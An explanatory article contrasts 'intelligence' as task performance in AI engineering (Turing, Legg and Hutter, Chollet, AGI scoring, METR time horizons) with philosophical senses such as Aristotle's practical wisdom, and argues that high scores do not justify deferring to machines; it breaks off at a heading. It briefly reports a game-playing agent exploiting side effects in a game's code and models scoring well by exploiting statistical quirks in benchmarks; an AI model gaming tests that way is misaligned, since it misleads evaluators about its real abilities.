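# "Intelligence" as Task Performance and as a Philosophical and Ethical Idea

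## What are the two senses of "intelligence", and how do they get confused?

"Intelligence" is both an everyday word for a quality of mind and a technical term in artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds computer systems to do work for which people use their minds. Engineers in that field usually use it to mean how well a system performs tasks or reaches goals. Philosophers, ethicists and theologians have often used it to mean more than this, including understanding, a relation to truth, and the judgement of which goals are worth pursuing. People confuse the two senses when they show that a machine is intelligent in the engineers' sense and then draw a conclusion that follows only from the other, such as that the machine understands or that people ought to let it decide things for them.

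Suppose a chess engine, a program that only plays chess, wins every game. It is playing a man who has sat at the board for nine hours, is shaking with tiredness and cannot bring himself to resign. His sister, who is watching, may barely know how the pieces move, but she sees that the game should stop, and she stops it. Onlookers could correctly call the engine intelligent for its play and the sister intelligent for recognizing that the game should end.

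The engine is intelligent in the *performance sense* because it does its task well, regardless of what happens inside it or what the goal is. The woman is intelligent in a *richer sense*, which can include understanding, a relation to truth (believing something because it is so), or good judgement about which goals to pursue. Writers who use this sense do not all include the same things in it.

The richer sense of intelligence also takes into account whether a goal is worth choosing. It therefore differs from performance even if, as an engineer might reply, the woman is performing well at a different and wider task, looking after her brother. Suppose a second woman wants to see her brother humiliated and skillfully keeps him at the board. She reaches her goal as well as the first woman did, so they are equally intelligent in the performance sense, but she is less intelligent in the richer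 sense because she chose a rotten goal.

The same machine behaviour can also be intelligent in one sense and not in the other. Frasca-Spada, in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, recounts an experiment in which an AI agent playing an old computer game scored many points with moves that looked random to expert players. The agent had found a side effect of shortcuts in the game's original code that a human player would hardly ever come across. The engineer James Albus defined intelligence in 1991 roughly as acting so as to raise the probability of success, and by that definition the agent's play was clearly intelligent. Frasca-Spada accepts this, but she also finds the play a mindless caricature of what people ordinarily mean by the word. She likes that the engineers' definition includes animals and plants, so that moths that eat holes in fine Kashmiri embroidery count as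 intelligent, but it bothers her that such a minimal notion seems to leave out the embroidery.

Some people use the ordinary word to mean still more. In *What do we mean by the word 'Intelligence'?*, a short essay on an online forum, Baxter suggests that intelligence in its fullest sense may include experience, so a system with no inner life could be enormously capable and still lack intelligence in that sense. The richer sense does not depend on this further claim. Someone can hold that intelligence involves understanding without having decided whether understanding involves feeling anything.

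### Facts, values and definitions

A descriptive question is about what is the case, such as whether the engine won. A *normative question* is about what is good, right, owed or permitted, such as whether the game should have gone on. Some words are clearly descriptive or clearly evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "square", "gold" and "wombat" as examples of descriptive terms, and "good", "ought" and "wrong" as examples of evaluative ones.

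Other words describe and evaluate at once. When we call a man brave, we report that he faced danger and also commend him for it. Philosophers use the term *thick concept* for a concept that makes a specific evaluation and also has substantial descriptive content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) lists "courageous", "generous" and "wise", the last of which is a close relative of "intelligent" in the richer sense. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Bernard Williams identified two marks of such concepts. Whether they apply depends on how the world is, and when they do apply, there is typically a reason to act one way rather than another.

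"Intelligent" in the richer sense seems thick by both of Williams's marks. Calling the woman at the chessboard intelligent describes what she noticed and also gives her brother a reason to listen to her next time. Engineers intend their use of the word to be purely descriptive, though whether they succeed is open to dispute. So a listener can hear a report of performance and think they have been given a reason to defer when they haven't.

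Engineers are entitled to their own meaning of "intelligence", because anyone may make a *stipulative definition*, which gives a technical term whatever meaning its author chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) adds that such a definition need not agree with earlier uses of the word. Its invented example defines a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that "raimex" really means something else. Raimexes are then certain to be rational, but only because the definition includes rationality. We would still have to find out whether any given creature or computer is a raimex.

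Suppose an engineer defines "intelligence" as the average score on a certain hundred tests. The machine with the top score is then the most intelligent by definition, and calling it that tells us only that it has the top score. A philosopher who objects that intelligence is really something deeper has missed the point of stipulating a definition. The engineer makes the opposite mistake if he goes on to treat the machine as a good judge of anything the tests did not cover.

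### Should the more intelligent guide the less intelligent?

Here is a short argument in which the two senses do real damage.

1. The more intelligent should guide the less intelligent.
2. This system is more intelligent than we are.
3. So this system should guide us.

The argument sounds fine. If "more intelligent" has the same meaning throughout, it is valid, and anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise is that for any *x* and *y*, if *x* is more intelligent than *y*, then *x* should guide *y*. When *x* is the system and *y* is ourselves, the conclusion follows.

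But people tend to accept the first premise with the richer sense in mind. They picture a good teacher or a sensible older sister, someone who understands more and judges better. They accept the second premise because of test results, which are evidence about performance. Read that way, the argument is really this:

1. Whoever has better understanding and judgement should guide whoever has worse.
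2. This system does better at tasks than we do.
3. So this system should guide us.

That is invalid. Imagine a system that beats people at every task anyone can set it, and that pursues whatever goal the last user typed in. The second premise is true of it. Even if the first premise is also true, it does not apply to this system, which has no judgement about ends, so the conclusion can be false while both premises are true. *Equivocation* is using one word in two senses, so that the premises of an argument fail to connect. An example is "Banks lend money, and the river has two banks, so the river has two things that lend money." Nobody falls for this, because the two meanings of "bank" are very different. The two meanings of "intelligent" are closely related, and in people they often go together (someone who is good at a job usually understands it), so the switch is much harder to notice.

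The natural repair is to keep the same meaning throughout. If both premises use the richer sense, the argument is valid again, but the second premise now means that the system understands more and judges ends better than people do, and a table of scores does not establish that. The defender has to add something like "whatever does better at tasks also judges better". This is a *bridge premise*, an extra premise that connects a fact about performance to a conclusion about understanding, goals, worth or authority.

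Suppose instead that "intelligence" has the performance sense in both premises. The scores then support the second premise, but the first becomes the claim that whatever does tasks better should guide whatever does them worse. That claim is itself a bridge premise, since it goes from performance straight to a "should", and it has lost the appeal it had when readers were picturing the sensible sister. A tax lawyer may be better than his clients at reaching almost any financial goal they give him, which is a reason to hire him but hardly a reason to let him choose their goals.

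A bridge premise may be true. There are serious arguments both for and against rule by the more competent. But someone has to state the premise and defend it, and switching between two senses of "intelligence" makes this seem unnecessary.

The guidance argument ends in a claim about authority. Three other conclusions are commonly drawn from a machine's performance, and each relies on a bridge premise of its own:

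- From "it answers medical questions better than doctors do" to "it understands medicine". The bridge is that nothing could do the first without the second.
- From "it is extremely good at finding means to its ends" to "it will have good ends". Here someone has to hold that skill in reaching goals brings with it some insight into which goals are worth reaching.
- From "it can do more than we can" to "it matters morally, perhaps more than we do". This needs a link between performance and moral status, which is the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake.

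These claims are separate, and accepting one does not commit anyone to the next. Most people think a mouse's pain matters, but nobody thinks mice should therefore make decisions for others. A tempting argument links several of the claims: the system performs so well that it must understand, so it must see what is good, so it should decide. Someone who is 80 per cent confident of each step, and treats the steps as independent, should be only about 51 per cent confident that all three hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

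People also confuse the two senses in the other direction. A sceptic who is convinced that a machine does not really understand anything may conclude that it cannot do difficult work or cause much harm. This conclusion assumes that performance at that level requires understanding. An enthusiast who infers understanding from high scores relies on the same assumption, and the sceptic presumably rejects it in that argument.

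### Why a stipulated meaning slips back

An author can give a technical term any meaning, and if the term were an invented word like "raimex", people would keep to that meaning. They find this harder with "intelligence" because the word was in use long before any engineer defined it, and engineers chose it because of what it already meant.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang separates a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a concept, from a working definition, which sets out how a researcher proposes to use it. He takes four requirements for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity means, among other things, that a definition of intelligence must be able to apply to an ordinary human being, or it would be about some other subject. Exactness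 means that researchers should not define intelligence using "mind", "wisdom" or "consciousness" unless they define those words first. Both requirements are sensible, but together they make it easy to confuse the two senses of "intelligence", because the first keeps the old word with its human associations, while the second tends to remove from the definition most of what the richer sense contained.

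Carnap used the term "explication" for this halfway procedure, which respects some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. It often works well. In set theory, mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this has some odd consequences that aren't part of the ordinary notion of a pair. They do no harm, because the definition preserves the only property that matters, which is that two pairs are identical exactly when their components match. Explicating "intelligence" is riskier because, outside the laboratory, people use the word to decide whom to trust and listen to, and a definition in terms of performance was never meant to preserve that function.

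The field's early attempts to define its work already relied on the older meaning of "intelligence". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", admitted that his field had no formal definition of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, McCarthy (1971) wrote that AI had to mean making computers "solve problems that people are called intelligent for solving". He also didn't judge intelligence by results alone. He remarked that a program could easily run mazes better than any rat or human, but that we would still not think it especially intelligent, because it would need so few of the known intellectual mechanisms. He expected that "intelligent" might one day become a technical term within a proper theory, but in the meantime he used its ordinary meaning to decide hard cases.

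Five years later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a more concrete form of the same habit in a paper titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers give the parts of their programs mnemonics, which are names that remind them what each part is for. A program produces the same output whether its main loop is called UNDERSTAND or BANANA. The name matters only to people who read the code, and, as Ireson-Paine writes in a summary of the paper, it describes what the programmer would like the program to do, not what it does. McDermott called such names *wishful mnemonics* and counted himself among the offenders.

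His remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and then see whether one can convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes him as saying that a researcher who names the loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent". This puts the burden of proof on the researcher but leaves open whether the loop implements some part of understanding.

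Replacing "intelligence" with "G0034" also helps test whole arguments. The argument becomes that whatever has more G0034 should guide whatever has less, that this system has more G0034 than we have, and that it should therefore guide us. Before agreeing, anyone would want to know what G0034 is. If told it was an average score on a hundred tests, they would want to know why a high average gives the system a right to guide people. People skip these questions when the argument uses the familiar word "intelligence".

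Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took up McDermott's phrase 45 years after he coined it and found the habit widespread. An IBM executive had claimed that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A lead researcher on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, said that late in one match it "thought it would win". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop that Mitchell opened, describes this slip in two stages. First, it seems natural to say that a program that extracts information from texts is "reading" them. Then, without further examination, it seems natural to believe that the program is doing much what people do when they read.

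Mitchell accepts that engineers use such language as shorthand and know what they mean by it. But she argues that the public and journalists do not, and that the shorthand can also unconsciously shape how the experts themselves think about their systems. The first claim is easy to believe. She supports the second with telling quotations but no experiment, so it remains a plausible conjecture.

Mitchell also extends the complaint from programs to the tests researchers run on them, where the effect is easiest to trace. Researchers had given their benchmarks names such as "Reading Comprehension Dataset" and "General Language Understanding Evaluation". After the best machines passed the scores recorded for humans, who were typically paid online workers, a news outlet ran a headline saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. According to Mitchell, the tests covered only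 narrow versions of the skills in their names, and machines could do well on many of them by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. Her low estimate of what machines could do dates from 2021, and systems have improved enormously since. But the headline was wrong however good the machines were, because the researchers had measured a score on a set of questions, and the word "reading" came from the name they had given the test.

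## What do engineers measure when they call a machine intelligent?

Engineers agree that intelligence, for their purposes, means how well a system performs tasks. They disagree about which tasks count, who should judge, and whether a system deserves credit for skill its builders put in. The best-known definitions since 1950 differ widely on these questions, but none of them makes a system's score depend on whether its goals are good.

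### Behaviour that people would call intelligent

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if judges cannot reliably tell the two apart. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) suggests that Turing saw how hard it would be to define intelligence directly and used the game to avoid doing so. The game tests only conversation, and the result depends only on the judge's impression.

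A very capable machine could fail the Turing test. Judges would recognize a computer that multiplies huge numbers in an instant, so a good contestant has to feign slowness and make typing errors, which makes this more a test of humanness than of intelligence. The result also depends on the judges. Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which a human being failed because, as one judge explained, "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Philosophers have worried more about the opposite case, a machine that passes and understands nothing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) adds that Turing meant the game largely as a device in a philosophical argument, and that researchers who treat it as a test leave judges to define intelligence when the judges have no definition either.

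Five years after Turing's paper, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer research project on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They described the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. This is broader than Turing's game, since a machine that proves theorems meets the description without passing for human. Like McCarthy's later description of the field, it relies on the ordinary use of the word "intelligent", and it judges machines as we judge human behaviour.

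Chollet thinks we can't judge a machine's intelligence by its skill in the way we judge a person's. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a woman who plays brilliantly must have learned to, and someone who can learn chess that well can probably learn a great deal else. Her chess is therefore good evidence of a general ability. But if engineers wrote the chess into a program, its play is mainly evidence of what they could do. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer managed something new, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the critics had correctly noticed that the machine had the skill without the learning that produces it in people.

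Chollet's argument assumes that intelligence is the ability to acquire skills. An engineer who wants only a strong chess program, and calls it intelligent because it wins, can accept everything he says about how people learn. But a problem arises if the engineer expects the program to be good at anything else.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They looked for what definitions from psychologists and AI researchers had in common, concluded that intelligence is how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments, and then expressed this definition mathematically.

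In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's score over all environments is

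Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
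- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter base their weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but we think someone who answers 58 has missed the point. Giving simpler environments more weight rewards agents that expect the world to be simple.

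Here is a toy example with invented numbers. Suppose there are only three environments. In one of them a lever pays out whenever the agent pulls it. In another the agent has to alternate between two levers, and in the last it has to find its way through a maze. (Real environments would need far longer programs than these.)

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
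| One lever | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Two levers | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.525. Agent B scores 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.4875. So A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does much better in two of the three environments. With a plain average, B would score higher, at 0.7 to A's 0.43 or so.

The weights also have odd effects on real cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that therefore carries little weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They are also unsure how well a human would do, since much of the brain handles input from human sense organs, and they allow that some learning algorithms might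 not be far behind. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in those of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines its score.

The formula also measures expected success, which can differ from actual success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and, for each one, asks you to say yes or no. You get the note if you say yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible person keeps saying yes, but unknown to you, the man will shoot you if you say yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what you knew.

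### What happens when the weights change

An environment's complexity depends on the *reference machine*, Legg and Hutter's term for the computer that runs the programs. A maze that takes a long program on one machine might take a very short one on another that has mazes built in.

Suppose a different reference machine reverses the weights in the toy example, so that the maze gets 1/2 and the single lever 1/8. Agent A now scores 0.2625 and agent B scores 0.7125. Both agents earn the same rewards on each task as before, but B has gone from slightly behind to far ahead.

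Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. They took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, namely the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. But even a few extra bits can greatly change an environment's weight, because the bits are in the exponent, so ten extra bits divide the weight by 1,024.

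Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly a malicious choice of reference machine can distort the score. It studied AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Hutter that no real computer can run. AIXI achieves the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. But consider an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where it is 1 for ever. The test's machine can be chosen so that this one environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

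A suitable choice of weights can also raise the score of any strategy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, as close to the maximum as you like. Leike and Hutter conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter accept that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and nobody would use one to compare two real systems. Their proofs therefore leave open whether sensible choices of machine would give very different results. But they do show that the mathematics doesn't exclude the unnatural ones, so a person has to decide which machines are sensible. An earlier attempt to find a uniquely natural machine failed. Requiring that the chosen machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine doesn't help much either, because somebody then has to choose the standard machine.

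Others have doubted the weighting for different reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justified favouring simple ones. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a usable test. In practice, anyone who uses the idea has to pick a finite sample of environments and a substitute for K.

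### Where the goal comes from

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the score would not depend on what the reward was for. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the reward comes from outside the agent, and the agent's only goal is to maximize it.

A simulated hospital could reward an agent for every patient it cures, and an otherwise identical one could reward it for every patient it harms. Weighting environments by simplicity would give no reason to favor the first hospital over the second. An agent with a very high score would do well in both, because it would learn which actions were rewarded and take them. Likewise, the woman who kept her exhausted brother at the chessboard to humiliate him would get full marks in an environment that rewarded humiliation.

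Legg and Hutter discuss moving the reward inside the agent, which would be closer to how people work, since the pain of touching something hot is internal. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent based on the state of the world, but for convenience they treat it as part of the environment. Even with a separate goal system, the agent's score would depend on how well it satisfied that system, whatever the system rewarded.

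This follows from how Legg and Hutter define intelligence. It gives no evidence about whether a real system could combine great ability with any goal.

### Skill that engineers can buy

Two women sit a Portuguese exam after three months of study and get the same mark. One has spoken Spanish all her life, and the other spoke only Korean before she started. Most people would say the Korean speaker is the better learner, because she had much more to learn.

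Chollet argues that engineers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice, so skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence. He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it had), and the difficulty of generalizing (roughly how far the new situations differ from the ones it practised on).

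His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. During training, the "intelligent system" produces a "skill program" that responds to a situation in the task. The task returns a score and feedback, which the system uses to produce a better program. After training, the last skill program faces new situations without further help from the system. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the intelligent system is the procedure that builds and trains the network. The finished network is a skill program, as is much of what people ordinarily call "an AI."

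Chollet's definition differs most clearly from Legg and Hutter's for an agent that doesn't learn at all. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can do well on the Legg–Hutter measure by using a table that lists what AIXI would do for a fixed number of initial steps. If the table is long enough, the agent's score comes as close as you like to AIXI's. Under Chollet's definition, this skill would not count as intelligence, because it was all built in beforehand. Both definitions do reward fast learning, since an agent has to learn quickly to score well in an unfamiliar environment, and Legg and Hutter say that their measure rewards learning from little data. But their measure doesn't subtract anything for what the agent knew at the start.

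Measuring the rate of learning is also awkward because a system that has finished learning has no current rate. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes a related measure of useful structure gained per unit of energy used, treats acquisition efficiency as only one part of intelligence. A trained system that no longer learns then has zero current efficiency without having zero intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more general doubt that efficient learning captures the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence, though it grants that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. Neither point would trouble Chollet much, because he says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research.

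Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. They tried to avoid any bias towards human beings, while he thinks a measure of general intelligence has to take human tasks and human starting knowledge as its frame of reference, because these are the only ones we can sensibly assess at present. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of grid puzzles meant to require only what people know more or less from birth. This includes small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles don't use words or even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean.

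In Chollet's measure, as in Legg and Hutter's, the goal comes from outside the system, because the scoring function is part of the task. Chollet assumes that the system tries to produce highly skilled programs, and writes that he does not attempt to model why it would.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Psychologists who study human intelligence distinguish a test from the ability it is meant to reveal. *AI Evaluation* (2014) makes the same distinction for machines. Tasks are instruments that measure abilities, much as a thermometer measures temperature, and abilities are constructs, or theoretical quantities that researchers infer from the results. Researchers can therefore use many different tasks to find out which broad abilities a machine has.

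*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that usually means a system that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

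| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

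Stronger models have appeared since, so the totals are mainly useful as an illustration. GPT-5's uneven profile is more interesting, with nearly full marks for knowledge, language and mathematics and zero for storing new memories. It would score about 97 per cent on a test of only those three strong subjects, and 30 per cent on a test of only working memory, the two kinds of long-term memory and vision. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten scores equally to reward breadth, but say that other weights could be reasonable, so the toy example's problem remains in a milder form. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) regroups the ten scores into two cognitive dimensions for a different purpose.

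Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a programmer can make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it an entire codebase to read each time. This may get the work done, but they don't count it as memory. They care to some extent about how a system produces its results, although they investigate this by setting more tests.

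Legg and Hutter had already objected to giving machines human intelligence tests. A computer could do well on such a test using only tricks for answering that sort of question, which is presumably not true of a person who does well. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid this problem by specifying tasks in general terms instead of fixing a list of questions, and by advising testers to rephrase questions that a model may have seen in training. They accept that, as a result, two graders may give the same system different scores.

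Their list is broad, covering the attribution of mental states to other people, planning, and even musical judgement. But planning here means devising steps towards a specific goal. No item tests whether a goal is worth having, so a system could score 100 per cent and still pursue whatever its user asked for.

### What engineers gain by leaving the goal out

Leaving out the goal is useful because it lets engineers compare systems that have almost nothing in common. A warehouse robot, a dog and a chess program have different goals, and the chess program may have none of its own, but engineers can measure how well each one reaches a goal that it has or is given. People can also agree on what a machine did in a test even when they disagree bitterly about what machines should do.

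Measuring intelligence as task performance also helps with prediction. Legg and Hutter say that a system with a very high score would be a powerful and flexible piece of technology whether or not one chose to call it intelligent. Psychologists similarly use IQ scores to predict how people will do at school. Someone who wants to know how dangerous a system could be needs a measure that fully counts competence even when it serves harmful goals. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic. If a test deducted points for harmful goals, such a system might get a low score that understated the danger.

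A score predicts performance on a job best when the job resembles the test. Agents A and B in the toy example have similar totals under the original weights, but B would be the better choice for help in a maze. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate, partly because it measures broad mental abilities and leaves out specialized job skills.

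### One model, two scores

Chollet's benchmark has had several successors, including the game-like ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Suppose a company's new model scores 60 per cent on a test of this kind with one harness and 97 per cent with another.

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test, giving the model the situation and passing back its moves. Suppose the same model gets the lower score with a plain harness that the testers use for every company's models, and the higher score with a harness that its own company built to help it keep track of a long task. The 37-point gap then does not reflect any improvement in the model.

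Which score measures the system's intelligence depends on what counts as the system. The plain harness gives a better comparison with rivals if the system is the model alone, but there is a case for the 97 per cent score if it is the whole product the company's engineers built. Chollet's original worry also applies, because engineers may build their own skill into a harness.

Even a perfect score on a benchmark would not show how well a system would do on other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this problem for Chollet's approach, arguing that a benchmark made from one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. It also finds the opposite fault in some performance-based definitions, which are so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

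Some evaluators now avoid the word "intelligence" in their headline measures. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a "Capabilities Index". METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports a *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. It later corrected a flaw that had modestly inflated the figures for recent models.

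A time horizon shares some weaknesses with the older measures. It depends on which tasks METR chooses, and METR says that its current tasks do not give reliable readings above 16 hours. But a time horizon is harder to misunderstand. Someone who hears that a model has a time horizon of 214 minutes will probably ask what sort of tasks were used, and is unlikely to conclude that the model should be given authority over anything.

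## What have philosophers and theologians meant by intelligence?

A swindler telephones retired people and sells them shares in a tin mine that closed decades ago. Within a minute he can tell whether a customer is lonely or greedy, and he remembers their grandchildren's names. He knows enough company law to stay out of court. When a pitch fails, he works out why and changes it. He has made a comfortable living this way for twenty years.

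The swindler is highly intelligent in the engineers' performance sense. Philosophers have disagreed for more than two thousand years about whether such a man is intelligent, and several famous ones would agree with the engineers. Many of them wrote in Greek, Latin, Arabic or Pali, whose words for intelligence do not correspond exactly to the English one, so the question is often which of several words a thinker would use for the swindler.

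### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the swindler's skill *deinotes*, or cleverness, which is the ability to do whatever leads to a target one has set oneself, and to hit it. He says cleverness deserves praise when the target is noble and calls it mere smartness when the target is bad, but the ability is the same. This is very close to the performance sense of intelligence.

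*Phronesis*, or *practical wisdom*, is the ability to deliberate well about how to live. It concerns life as a whole, whereas a doctor's deliberation concerns only health. A practically wise person has to be clever, since someone who fails to carry out every good plan isn't wise. But she also needs good goals, and Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

His argument depends on where practical reasoning starts. The swindler's might go like this:

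1. The best life is the one with the most money in it.
2. This widow will pay if I ask after her grandson.
3. So I should ask after her grandson.

Aristotle would find the mistake in the premise about the best life, since the conclusion would be sensible enough if the premises were true. He holds that wickedness deceives people about the starting points of action, so that only a good person sees clearly what is best. Pleasure and pain spoil a man's judgement about what to do but not about the angles of a triangle, so the swindler can do his sums correctly and still be wrong about what the money is for.

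Aristotle also discusses a clever bad man who calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, but "will have got for himself a great evil". The evil falls on the man himself, which helps explain why Aristotle treats bad ends as a failure of thought as well as of decency. Aristotle thinks that everyone wants to live well and that the bad man is mistaken about what that means. This argument works only if there is a truth about how human beings should live. A reader who doubts that can keep Aristotle's notion of cleverness, but will have trouble saying what the practically wise person knows that the clever one doesn't.

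Scholars still argue about how two of Aristotle's remarks on practical wisdom fit together. He writes that virtue makes people aim at the right goal while practical wisdom makes them take the right means, but he also writes that practical wisdom correctly grasps the goal. The first remark alone would make practical wisdom only a skill at finding means to a goal supplied from outside, much as the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula supply the reward. The swindler lacks practical wisdom on either reading, because both require a good goal.

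Practical wisdom also differs from ordinary skills in how deliberate mistakes reflect on the person who makes them. A pianist who plays wrong notes on purpose is better than one who can't help it, but Aristotle thinks that in matters of practical wisdom a deliberate mistake is worse than an accidental one. For example, a man who knowingly cheats a widow is worse than one who does so by accident.

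Brilliance in other fields doesn't guarantee practical wisdom. Aristotle observes that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because mathematics deals in abstractions and practical wisdom takes long experience of particular cases. People said the early philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew remarkable and difficult things but didn't know what was good for them. These observations are a challenge for anyone who infers from high marks in mathematics that a person has good judgement about which goals to pursue.

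Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian who adopted much of Aristotle's ethics, considered a case very like the swindler's. *Whether prudence can be in sinners*, available from CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, discusses prudence, the Latin tradition's name for practical wisdom. Aquinas notes that people speak of "a good robber" and might likewise call a robber prudent because he finds suitable ways of robbing. He calls this false prudence, which the swindler plainly has.

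Aquinas holds that a merchant or a sailor can have a prudence that is real but incomplete, because it serves a good end in one area of life. Bad people can have this too, so a swindler who handles his boat well can be called a prudent sailor. But he can't have complete prudence, which means understanding what is good for a whole life and acting on it. Much ordinary competence is like the sailor's. A woman who is excellent at dispatching ambulances serves a good end, but her skill is very little evidence of how well she would run her own life, let alone anyone else's.

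### Reasoning and understanding

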